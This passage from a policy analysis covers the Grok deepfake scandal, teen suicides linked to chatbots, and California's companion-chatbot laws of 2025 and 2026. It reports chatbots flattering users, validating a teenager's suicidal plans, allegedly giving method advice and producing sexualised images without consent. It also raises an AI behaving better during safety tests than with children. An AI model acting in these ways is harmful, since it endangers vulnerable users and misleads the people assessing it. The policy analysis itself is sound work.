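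The new American law was of limited use. Its removal duties took effect four months later, on 19 May 2026, according to the National Law Review. The criminal provisions were already in force, but they cover nudity and sexual conduct, and a picture of a woman in a bikini usually shows neither. They also punish whoever knowingly publishes an image, and it is unclear who that is when a user requests a picture and a chatbot posts it. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from many claims over what their users post, but the Congressional Research Service points out that this protection depends on whether the company helped to create the material. xAI would have trouble arguing that it did not help to create Grok's images.

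Grok was also a hard test of the supply-chain theory. Miotti and Wasil had assumed that the worst tools would be ones people download, since a company that runs its own model can filter requests and ban abusers. xAI ran its own model and had that control. One identifiable group of companies was the developer, model provider and publisher, yet the images still appeared in public. A company that keeps its model behind an interface can prevent abuse, but it still needs a reason to do so. This strengthens the argument for liability and weakens the suggestion that restricting downloads would solve most of the problem.

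### Who responded to Grok

Given their 2024 alliance, both camps should have found it easy to act together on the Grok scandal. It involved named victims and a single company, whose basic safeguards had failed and whose owner had signed the pause letter.

The main joint letters nonetheless came from the ethics side. On 14 January 2026, a coalition of 28 groups wrote to the heads of Apple and Google, asking them to remove X and Grok from their app stores. The feminist group UltraViolet led the coalition, which also included NOW and the parents' organisation ParentsTogether Action. In early February, groups including the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the consumer organisations Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America asked the US government to stop federal agencies from using Grok.

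No catastrophic-risk group led either letter. ControlAI had once promoted a complete deepfake policy but says it ended that campaign in June 2024. Individual catastrophic-risk advocates may well have condemned Grok, and many had criticised xAI's safety practices before. If the test of unity is signing the same text, though, the evidence is much weaker for Grok than for the 2024 letters.

A likely reason is that catastrophic-risk groups' help was no longer needed. In early 2024 few politicians were working on deepfakes, so a well-funded group with a draft bill could lead. By 2026 women's organisations, regulators and prosecutors were already pursuing X. Catastrophic-risk groups had also turned to laws aimed directly at advanced AI, so they had less use for deepfakes as a precedent.

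### Rules on "nudify" tools after Grok

The laws that followed came closer to the supply-chain idea than the Take It Down Act had. Britain brought into force an offence of creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone to create one, so victims no longer had to wait for the image to be published. The government also promised to ban the supply of nudify tools through its Crime and Policing Bill. Miotti and Wasil had criticised an earlier British bill because prosecutors might have to prove that a toolmaker intended the abuse, which a company could deny by claiming its product was for consensual editing. A ban on the tools themselves is harder to evade this way, but it requires deciding when a general image editor becomes a nudify tool.

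The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act again on 13 January 2026, while the Grok images were still in the news. The bill would let victims sue the people who make and spread sexual deepfakes. It too lacks the general duty on developers that the 2024 campaign wanted.

The European Union first relied on existing laws. Balueva and Karagianni (2026), in *Generative AI and Gender-Based Violence in Europe*, describe a growing dependence on instruments such as the Digital Services Act, which mainly governs how platforms handle content once it is online. In *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions and is firmly in the ethics camp, called for faster enforcement, substantial fines and an inquiry into whether victims should receive compensation. The group also noted that making a sexual deepfake without consent was not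 yet an offence in its own right in Germany, where the justice ministry was drafting a law.

In 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member states both backed banning AI systems that generate such images. The ban would be added to the short list of outright prohibitions in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It would apply to developers and providers as well as users, as Critch's letter had asked two years earlier.

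## Chatbot-linked suicides and California's two bills of 2025

In the chatbot cases that shaped California's laws in 2025, a teenager wrote to a commercial product and the product answered. There was no user to blame, as there is when someone requests a sexual deepfake, so the company that ran the product was the obvious target for legislators. In September 2025 they passed two bills on companion chatbots, AI systems that hold human-like conversation and sustain a relationship with the user over time. On 13 October Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) and vetoed the stricter Assembly Bill 1064 (AB 1064).

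### The deaths and the leaked rules

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of conversation on Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. His chatbot imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Legislative staff reprinted some of the messages in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). He told the chatbot that he sometimes thought about killing himself, and it replied in character that he should not talk like that. On the night he died, he wrote that he would come home to it, and it urged him to do so.

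His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She claims that it used addictive design and inappropriate subject matter to lure her son in, and that the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" seconds before his death. Those words appear in the messages, but it is unclear from the messages whether the reply encouraged suicide or merely continued a role-play. Still, an attentive adult who had read his earlier messages would have been alarmed.

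State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, cited the case throughout his campaign for the bill. His office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* blames the chatbot for being unable to respond with empathy or with the resources Setzer needed. The complaint about empathy is hard to reconcile with the published messages, which are full of simulated feeling. However, the messages contain no referral to a crisis line or to another person.

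Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents' suit against OpenAI alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from asking his family for help and gave him extensive advice on methods. In the messages that legislative staff reprinted, ChatGPT offers to talk without judgement, acknowledges what he was planning and still answers practical questions about it. These few excerpts can't show how often ChatGPT pointed him towards help, and whether its answers caused his death is for a court to decide. Both families' suits were pending when the legislature voted.

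Much less is on record about Juliana Peralta of Colorado. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) names her with Setzer and Raine among at least three teenagers who took their own lives after confiding in AI. Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, and its account does not establish that AI caused the deaths. Peralta's family has also sued, and its claims about the chatbot's role in her death are also allegations.

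In 2025, a leaked copy of the chatbot rules at Meta, Facebook's parent company, showed that it allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, according to CalMatters, a nonprofit news site. The rules do not show how often the chatbots had these conversations or what harm followed.

Legislative staff collected other cases, including a Texas lawsuit alleging that a chatbot encouraged an autistic 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that it could understand children who kill their parents. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) also describes a Belgian father who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot about climate change. His death became public in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, but California's bills came only after the deaths of teenagers.

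None of these cases shows how common such harm is. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, cites a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. With that many users, some suicides would follow chatbot use by coincidence. The analysis also cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot said it had temporarily halted their suicidal thoughts. The legislators were reacting to what the chatbots had written, which would be disturbing even if the effect on suicide rates proved small.

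Supporters of regulation gave different explanations for that behaviour. Legislative staff emphasised sycophancy, a tendency chatbots pick up in training to flatter users and agree with them, while Common Sense Media focused on companies' choice to design products that simulate intimacy.

### The two bills compared

Raine had used a general assistant, not an app sold for companionship, so a law limited to companion apps would not have covered his case. Both bills define a companion chatbot by what it can do, broadly enough to include ChatGPT, but they differ in nearly everything else. The table compares the signed text of SB 243, from LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), with the final version of AB 1064, as summarised in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025).

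| Clause | SB 243 (signed) | AB 1064 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | Users under 18 |
| Definition of a companion chatbot | Gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship | Remembers the user, asks unprompted emotional questions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters |
| Central rule | Companies must disclose, refer and report | Companies may not offer the chatbot to a child unless it is "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms |
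| Suicide and self-harm | Companies need a published protocol for preventing such content, including referrals to crisis services | The chatbot must not be foreseeably capable of encouraging either |
| Sexual content | "Reasonable measures" against explicit images, and against directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct | The chatbot must not be foreseeably capable of erotic or sexually explicit interactions with a child |
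| Other harms | No specific rule | Encouraging violence, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating or crime; unsupervised therapy; discouraging a child from seeking help; putting flattery above accuracy or safety; putting engagement above the safeguards |
| Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | To known minors, and to anyone whom it would otherwise mislead | None |
| Reminders | Every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | None |
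| Age | Duties to minors apply only if the company knows the user's age | The same until 2027; after that, companies must reasonably determine that a user is not a child |
| Reports | Annual, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Anyone injured by a violation may sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general may sue, as may a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf |

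SB 243 mostly regulates a company's procedures. A company that keeps an adequate protocol for preventing content about suicide and sends the required notices does not break the law just because its chatbot gives one terrible answer. No protocol works every time, so the law does not guarantee what Garcia said after the signing, that a companion chatbot would no longer "be able to speak to a child or vulnerable individual about suicide".

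AB 1064 would have regulated what chatbots were capable of. CalMatters summarised it as barring chatbots unless companies showed that the products could not foreseeably harm a child. But the bill set up no office to inspect products before release, so whether a chatbot met this standard would have come up only in court, when the attorney general or an injured family sued. The bill would still have changed companies' incentives, because a firm unsure of its chatbot could have avoided the risk of a lawsuit only by redesigning it or keeping children out.

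Industry groups objected mainly that SB 243 defined companion chatbots too broadly. They also opposed its private right of action, which lets injured people sue instead of leaving enforcement to officials. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that companies would face lawsuits over trivial faults, such as a glitch that delayed a three-hour reminder. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2025) answered that a plaintiff must have suffered an "injury in fact", which means a real and specific harm, so a missed notice alone would not be enough. Committee staff also expected that anyone who met this test would usually claim actual damages, and that these would exceed $1,000. The right to sue therefore matters more for families in Garcia's position than for users who miss a reminder.

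### How SB 243 lost its supporters

SB 243 began as a tougher bill. *Companion chatbots* (2025), by Senate Judiciary Committee staff, describes the March 2025 version, which would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to spend more time chatting. It would also have required regular third-party audits and a notice to every user, regardless of age, at the start of each conversation and every three hours afterwards. Companies would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often a chatbot raised the subject.

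The bill's registered supporters in April were the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the California State Association of Psychiatrists, Common Sense Media and the National AI Youth Council. By 15 July it had eight supporters. The new ones included Tech Oversight California, whose parent group campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and the Transparency Coalition, which wants more openness about AI products. No catastrophic-risk group had registered, and neither had the broker organisation Encode.

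TechNet and its allies argued that audits added cost without making users much safer. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection disagreed in *Companion chatbots* (2025), reasoning that outside auditors keep companies from "grading their own homework". Staff also thought companies could easily produce the reports, because large developers already had systems that detected suicidal messages.

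The amendments of 4 September nonetheless removed the audits, the ban on engagement rewards and the count of how often chatbots raised suicide themselves. That count would have been especially useful for finding out whether Setzer's and Raine's conversations were exceptional. In its place, companies must report how many crisis referrals they send and describe their protocols. Reporting would not start until July 2027. The amended bill also limited three-hour reminders to known minors, and companies had to tell other users that they were talking to AI only if those users might otherwise think it human. Some video-game characters and smart speakers were exempt.

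Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California pediatricians withdrew their support for SB 243 days before the final vote. Lima-Strong (2025) quotes their letters in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, an article for the news site Tech Policy Press. Tech Oversight complained that the amendments "set the lowest possible bar" for protecting minors. The pediatricians feared that parents would wrongly believe their children were safe, and wrote that without the audits and other protections the bill "risks becoming an empty gesture rather than meaningful policy".

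The critics were right that the bill had become much weaker, but "empty gesture" goes too far. It still required a suicide protocol, which California law had not previously required, and it kept the right to sue. The exemption for video games is also narrower than Tech Oversight's letter implies, because it covers only characters that stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The letter's complaint about age is harder to answer, because a company owes the extra duties only to users it knows to be minors and so has a reason to avoid learning users' ages.

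The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for large technology companies, had opposed SB 243 since April, but after the changes it praised the bill for protecting children "while also not creating an overbroad ban on AI products", according to CalMatters. The Chamber of Progress, which Google, Apple and Amazon help to fund, also came to support the bill. Both groups preferred SB 243 to the stricter AB 1064, so they supported it partly to defeat AB 1064. TechNet still had reservations about SB 243, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups, asked Newsom to veto both bills.

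The last official list, which staff prepared for the Senate's final vote on 11 September, appears in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025). It names three supporters:

- the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a project of the good-government group California Common Cause
- the California State Association of Psychiatrists
- the National AI Youth Council

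The list includes no catastrophic-risk groups. The psychiatrists and the youth council aren't established ethics advocates either, so almost nothing on the list could count as an alliance between the camps.

The official list of SB 243's supporters and opponents may be out of date. It still includes CCIA among the opponents, and the psychiatrists' letter that staff quote beside it praises the reporting of suicidal thoughts detected among minors, which the bill no longer required. The list omits the Transparency Coalition, which congratulated Padilla after the signing and called the law "an important first step". Garcia, who had testified for the bill at several hearings, also welcomed it. SB 243 therefore had more supporters than the list shows, but there is no sign that catastrophic-risk advocates were among them.

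Padilla defended the compromises by pointing out that a bill protects nobody unless the legislature passes it and the governor signs it. The Assembly approved SB 243 by 59 votes to 1, and the Senate by 33 to 3.

### The free-speech objection

The digital-rights group EFF, which had fought the Take It Down Act's removal rule, opposed SB 243 from its first hearing through the last official list of its opponents. It argued that the bill violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. American courts apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the restriction serves a compelling purpose and is as narrow as possible, and most such laws fail this test.

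EFF objected to three provisions. It thought the ban on engagement rewards would limit what adults could experience, and that there was no good evidence that chatbot addiction was a serious enough problem to justify this. It accepted that the state probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide, but found the duty to have a "protocol" so vague that companies could not tell what would satisfy it. It also opposed the compulsory warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, because requiring it assumes that every such product is risky.

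The September amendments removed the engagement rule that was the subject of EFF's first complaint, though the official analysis continued to list that complaint. The amendments may have strengthened EFF's complaint about the protocol. The earlier versions required a company to have a plan for responding when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. The signed law requires a plan to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide-related content at all, which regulates its output more directly. EFF's objection to the warning seems weaker, since "may not be suitable for some minors" is a very modest claim.

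Staff of the Assembly's judiciary committee were more worried about the annual reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court had blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech, misinformation and other disputed categories. A duty to count suicidal messages might raise the same problem. The staff thought SB 243 was safer because it concerned a public-health risk rather than political opinion and did not require companies to adopt any particular policy on speech. The final law is probably safer still, because it requires companies to count only the referrals they send. The staff also expected courts to accept the notice that a chatbot is not human, because governments may require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts.

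The Future of Privacy Forum warns that, to detect suicidal users, a company may need to monitor private conversations, draw conclusions about users' mental health and keep records of both. The law forbids identifying details in the annual reports but has few provisions on what the company itself may store.

EFF's reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to AB 1064, which listed the kinds of speech a child's chatbot must be incapable of producing. But EFF is not on the official list of that bill's opponents, which consists of six business or industry associations. EFF may not have had enough staff to write a letter. The free-speech dispute did not split the ethics camp from the catastrophic-risk camp, because no catastrophic-risk group had registered a position on SB 243.

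### The alliance behind AB 1064

AB 1064 began as a much broader bill on children and AI. The original version would have created a board to sort AI products for children by level of risk. By July the bill covered several kinds of AI product, including those that collected children's biometric data or gave children "social scores", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). It also restricted the use of children's personal information to train AI. Ethics advocates commonly raise these concerns. Another clause protected whistleblowers, and catastrophic-risk advocates often want such protection for employees of AI companies.

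On 5 September, amendments removed all of this and left only the rule on companion chatbots. Common Sense Media attributed the narrowing to the state's budget problems, while legislative staff noted that it addressed provisions that had drawn objections. The bill was now almost entirely a response to the chatbot cases. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told Lima-Strong that the outcry over those cases had helped it pass the legislature with votes from both parties.

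AB 1064 kept many of its supporters and gained more. The official list of 8 September has 23 names, compared with three for SB 243. Most are child-safety, medical and parents' groups, such as Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the California pediatricians, but the list also includes the Center for AI and Digital Policy and Encode. *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025), from Common Sense Media, adds the Tech Justice Law Project, also an ethics advocate. By 22 September, Common Sense Media counted nearly 70 supporting organisations, including the California Catholic Conference. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also backed the bill. Several of the bill's supporters also signed Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), which concerned the most advanced AI models.

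Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, cited Raine and Setzer when he argued for AB 1064. He said their stories showed that AI moves faster than social media and could become "far more dangerous for children". He did not mention bioweapons or loss of control, although Encode warns of both elsewhere. An ethics advocate or a worried parent could have said the same, which probably helped Encode fit into a coalition of child-safety groups.

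AB 1064's 23 official supporters include ethics advocates but no group that works mainly on catastrophic risk. The bill united the two camps only if Encode, a broker organisation and partner of the catastrophic-risk camp, can represent that camp. It is safer to say that the bill brought ethics advocates into a child-safety campaign that Encode also joined. AB 1064 still came a good deal closer to uniting the camps than SB 243 did.

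On 6 October, Adam Raine's parents and 153 other parents who linked their children's deaths to social media or AI also asked Newsom to sign the bill and another child-safety bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids' Online Safety* (2025).

### Newsom's veto and the answer to it

Newsom called the interactions that AB 1064 addressed "abhorrent" and said he strongly supported its goal. He objected that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He thought teenagers needed to learn to use these tools safely, which includes checking their output for bias and misinformation, and could not do so if the law barred them from using the tools. He pointed to SB 243 as a foundation and promised to work on another bill the following year.

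The industry had made the same argument in more detail. CCIA (2025) asked for a veto on 19 September, complaining of vague definitions and unreasonable standards for what companies should know. In arguments printed by legislative staff, its coalition asked how a general-purpose chatbot could be incapable of encouraging disordered eating, since ordinary weight-loss advice might do so if a child had an eating disorder the company didn't know about. The coalition also worried about the rule against putting a user's beliefs above factual accuracy, because a strictly accurate answer could be the wrong one when a seven-year-old asks whether Santa is real or a child asks whether a sick parent will die.

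Bauer-Kahan argued that AB 1064 required chatbots for children to be "safe by design" and did not ban them. After the veto, she said she was "sorely disappointed to see Governor Newsom side with Big Tech" rather than bereaved families (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, blamed the technology lobby and promised to try again.

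Newsom's worry about the wording was reasonable. Developers cannot guarantee that a large language model will never write something harmful, and someone who has followed the news could foresee almost any harmful answer. "Not foreseeably capable" is therefore a very demanding standard, and the clause about beliefs and accuracy would have been hard to apply even if everyone had acted in good faith.

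But the veto message does not mention a way companies could have complied without shutting children out. AB 1064 applied only to chatbots that remembered the user, asked unprompted emotional questions and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot had to do all three, so a version for minors that never asked the emotional questions would have fallen outside the definition. A maths tutor, for example, does not need to ask them. Adam Kovacevich, the head of the Chamber of Progress, claimed it would be hard to find an AI tool that did not fit the definition. Many popular chatbots probably did fit it at the time, but the purpose of the bill was to change how they worked. Companies might still have found it cheaper to exclude teenagers, so neither side could be sure what would have happened.

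Critics had better grounds for saying that the industry got most of what it wanted. Two people briefed on the matter told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on the amendments that weakened SB 243, and Padilla said he had worked "very collaboratively" with the office. TechNet thanked the governor for the veto. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign", but the public figures available in September were smaller. In the first half of 2025, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California, CCIA $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000, spread over many bills. Common Sense Media reported more than $94,000. These figures exclude the summer, when the fight over the bills was most intense.

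AB 1064 passed the Senate by 31 votes to 6 and the Assembly by 60 to 8, both more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The legislature did not override the veto, and the state's next chatbot law, Adam's Law of 2026, built on SB 243. The deaths had united Encode, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the Tech Justice Law Project in support of AB 1064, but none of the three appears among the registered supporters of SB 243, which became law in 2025.

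## OpenAI's ballot measure and the California law of 2026

After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media filed a ballot initiative on children's use of AI. Anyone in California who collects enough signatures can put a proposed law on the ballot, and the governor cannot veto it if it passes. OpenAI then filed a competing initiative (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In January 2026 the two organisations joined forces, and several groups that had backed AB 1064 alongside Common Sense Media opposed them.

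### Two rival initiatives become one

OpenAI's initiative largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026), while Common Sense Media's would have added bans on children using certain AI systems. Under the terms of both, if both passed, the one with more yes votes would prevail. Voters who wanted to protect children could easily have approved both, and OpenAI's milder measure, backed by a large advertising budget, might then have cancelled the stricter one.

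On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a merged ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and OpenAI promised at least $10 million for it. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* called the partnership a surprising turn, because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed Common Sense Media's bill only months earlier.

The measure would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages and apply filters and protective settings to anyone who seemed to be under 18. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) adds that the measure would also have banned targeted advertising and the sharing of children's data without parental consent. In its announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) also listed parental controls, a ban on simulated romance with children, independent safety audits, and enforcement by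 the state attorney general.

Common Sense Media gave up its bans on access for filters and settings, and accepted weaker enforcement than in AB 1064, which had let families sue. OpenAI gave up a text that would have required very little of it, and accepted outside audits like those cut from SB 243. On paper, this was a respectable bargain for Common Sense Media, except on lawsuits.

### The campaign against the measure

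The first organised criticism came in February from the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California. LAist reported that they circulated a letter to lawmakers. According to the letter, published by Common Cause (2026), the measure "would exempt AI companies from the robust framework of laws" that already protected consumers. The charge was serious because families were suing chatbot companies under general law. A judge had let Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI go ahead on a product liability theory, and it later settled.

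By 12 February the sponsors had put the measure on hold without formally abandoning it. Encode and the child-safety group Fairplay welcomed the decision in a joint statement (Fairplay, 2026), called the initiative "ill-conceived" and promised to oppose any bill that mirrored it. On 18 March more than two dozen groups, including Encode, the Center for Humane Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely.

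EPIC (2026) summarises the signatories' objections. They thought the measure defined harm too narrowly and limited families' ability to sue. They also objected to a company writing the rules for harms its own product was accused of causing: "A company with this record does not get to write the rules." They pointed out that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. OpenAI had also disclosed that more than a million people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, though this figure doesn't measure how well ChatGPT responds.

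EPIC also complained that the measure would "cement" inadequate protections. CalMatters described the measure as an amendment to the state constitution, whereas Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* described it as a change to state law. The objection has merit either way, because California's legislature generally cannot change a voter-approved measure without another public vote, unless the measure allows it. A weak definition of harm could therefore have lasted for years while the technology changed.

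The sponsors defended the measure by saying it would do more for children than any other in the country. Common Sense Media stressed that it had written the merged text and that OpenAI was supporting it. This partly answers the complaint about authorship, and it makes EPIC's claim that the measure "was designed to protect OpenAI, not children" look too sweeping. A company seeking only protection would probably not have volunteered for audits. But the defence did not address lawsuits, which OpenAI had an obvious interest in limiting.

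EPIC is an ethics advocate. The Center for Humane Technology became known for criticising addictive social media and now warns about both present and catastrophic risks from AI, so it is closer to a broker organisation, like Encode. The letter united ethics advocates with groups linked to the catastrophic-risk camp. But none of these three signatories works mainly on catastrophic risk, so the letter is about as strong a sign of unity as AB 1064's list of supporters. Common Sense Media, which had led the AB 1064 coalition, was on the other side.

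### What Adam's Law requires

Meanwhile, Senator Padilla introduced SB 1119, and Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan carried a nearly identical bill in the Assembly. Adam Raine's mother, Maria, testified for the bills, according to Wicks (2026). Senate Judiciary Committee staff traced the bills to meetings that followed the AB 1064 veto, while staff of the Assembly's privacy committee wrote that they also built on the ballot measure's framework. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the subject's return to the legislature. It opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction".

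The legislature named the law after Adam Raine. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text, which keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. Companies must determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, so not knowing a user's age no longer exempts them from their duties to minors.

Apps will mostly determine a user's age by reading a signal that phones and computers must send from 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Chatbots opened in a web browser may not receive the signal. Their operators may have to estimate age from a face or check an identity document, because the attorney general's draft rules do not accept a user's own statement of their age.

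Companies that admit children have further duties, most of which begin on 1 July 2027:

- They must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and reduce the risks they find.
- They must refer children who may be suicidal to crisis services. If the threat is credible and imminent, they must also alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.
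- They must limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting.
- They must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.
- They may not sell children's personal information or use it to target advertising in a chat.

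A company that excludes minors avoids nearly all of these requirements. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not allow users under 18. That slightly overstates the exemption, since the law still requires such a company to check ages and publish how it does so. The exemption also gives companies a reason to exclude teenagers, which was Newsom's objection to AB 1064. The new law does at least set out in detail how companies can keep serving teenagers.

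### Why the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed the bill

The Children's Advocacy Institute, part of the University of San Diego's law school, backed AB 1064 in 2025 with Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project. In April 2026 it opposed SB 1119, as did the technology industry's trade associations, while Encode supported the bill. A California Legislature committee analysis lists only CITED, Children Now, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition as other supporters at that stage.

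The trade associations thought "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm" was too vague a standard for companies to apply, while the institute thought the word "severe" made it too lenient. The institute mainly objected that the bill did not prohibit companies from "emotionally manipulating children" to keep them coming back. AB 1064 had gone further on this point.

It also warned that the greatest threat to any risk assessment was "the AI cheating". The passage does not explain the phrase, which presumably means that a chatbot might behave better during a test than it does with a child. Catastrophic-risk researchers have a similar worry, that a dangerous model could recognise a test and pass it. In the committee record, the point came from a child-safety organisation with no apparent interest in extinction, and no catastrophic-risk group made it.

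By May a second organisation, Parent Collective, had joined the opposition, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. By mid-June both had moved to "support if amended". They now asked for three rules from a similar New York bill:

- If a chatbot encouraged a child to do something self-destructive and the child did it, courts would presume that the chatbot caused the injury, and the company would have to prove otherwise.
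- Companies could not use their terms of service to make families give up their right to sue.
- A family could recover the full damages from any one of several companies responsible for the harm.

Staff of the Assembly's judiciary committee were unconvinced. They thought that courts would already refuse to enforce most such waivers and that another California law limited shared liability to economic losses. They also worried that the presumption might seem to bias the courts towards one side.

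Of the three, the presumption would have mattered most to families. Suicide usually has several causes, so it is very hard for a family to prove that a chatbot's messages were decisive, especially when the company knows far more about how the system works. The staff's concern about fairness was reasonable, but a company could have rebutted the presumption with evidence, much of which it would usually have had itself.

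Encode supported the bill but also urged lawmakers to strengthen it, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of 1 July. Encode therefore seems to have differed mostly over tactics from the institute, which withheld its support.

The July list has ten supporters, including Common Sense Media, which had not been on the April or May lists. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, the only established ethics advocate among them, asked lawmakers to ban unpredictable rewards designed to keep children chatting, the training of models on their conversations, and features that simulate intimacy. Oakland Privacy, a local anti-surveillance group, would support the bill if lawmakers amended it, and wanted its protections to cover adults as well. No group that works mainly on catastrophic risk appears on the lists from April to July, either for or against the bill. Neither does EFF, which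 had opposed SB 243 on free-speech grounds.

### Changes before the final vote

The bill changed substantially between the July hearing and the last vote of the session. The table compares the version that the Assembly's privacy committee considered with the law Newsom signed.

| Provision | Bill at the July hearing | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before a new or substantially changed chatbot is released |
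| Independent audit | Every year, once the attorney general had written rules | By 2029, then generally every two years; companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032 |
| Access to audits | Attorney general receives the reports and may share them with researchers | Attorney general receives a summary and may request the report for cause; the company publishes a shorter summary |
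| Alerts to a parent with a linked account | Within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk of harm | For a credible, imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, unless the company connects the child to a crisis line instead |
| Chatbot's memory of past conversations | Conversations deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agrees otherwise | Off by default, but companies may leave it on for users aged 16 and 17 if they add safeguards |
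| Push notifications | Off during certain hours | Off by default |
| Romance and emotional reliance | No specific rule | Companies must take reasonable measures against both |
| Families' suits | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages only; emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress" |

The rules on what a chatbot may do with a child became stricter. The new clauses on romance and emotional reliance address part of the institute's original complaint, although they require only "reasonable measures". The rules on audits and lawsuits became looser, and the final text contains none of the three New York provisions. Removing punitive damages takes away much of a large company's financial risk, because these awards, meant to punish especially bad conduct, can far exceed a family's actual losses.

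Several changes match industry complaints. The industry's coalition had objected to annual assessments, the cost of audits, punitive damages and a ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers. The final law replaced that ban with a rule against disproportionate praise or flattery. The match does not prove who obtained each change, and some changes make sense on their merits. For example, testing a chatbot before a major update may protect children better than testing it on a fixed date each year.

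The law also requires a company that knows a child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot to notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Chat logs are central to the suits against OpenAI and Character.AI, so this requirement could greatly help future plaintiffs. The law's remedies add to those under other laws, which avoids the exemption that CITED and Tech Oversight California had feared the ballot measure would create.

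The July list predates these amendments, so it cannot show whether Encode accepted the weaker right to sue or whether the institute ever came to support the bill. Adam Raine's parents supported the amended bill, calling it "a serious and much needed step forward" in Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. The Assembly passed the bill by 64 votes to 4, and the Senate gave final approval on 31 August by 39 to 0. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom signed it on 10 September, together with a law restricting teenagers' use of "addictive" social media.

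### OpenAI's change of position

A year earlier, OpenAI had wanted fewer state rules. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, the company called on California to align its regulation with national standards (OpenAI, 2025). It warned that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without making AI safer, and suggested that similar rules on transistors would have made the space race harder to win.

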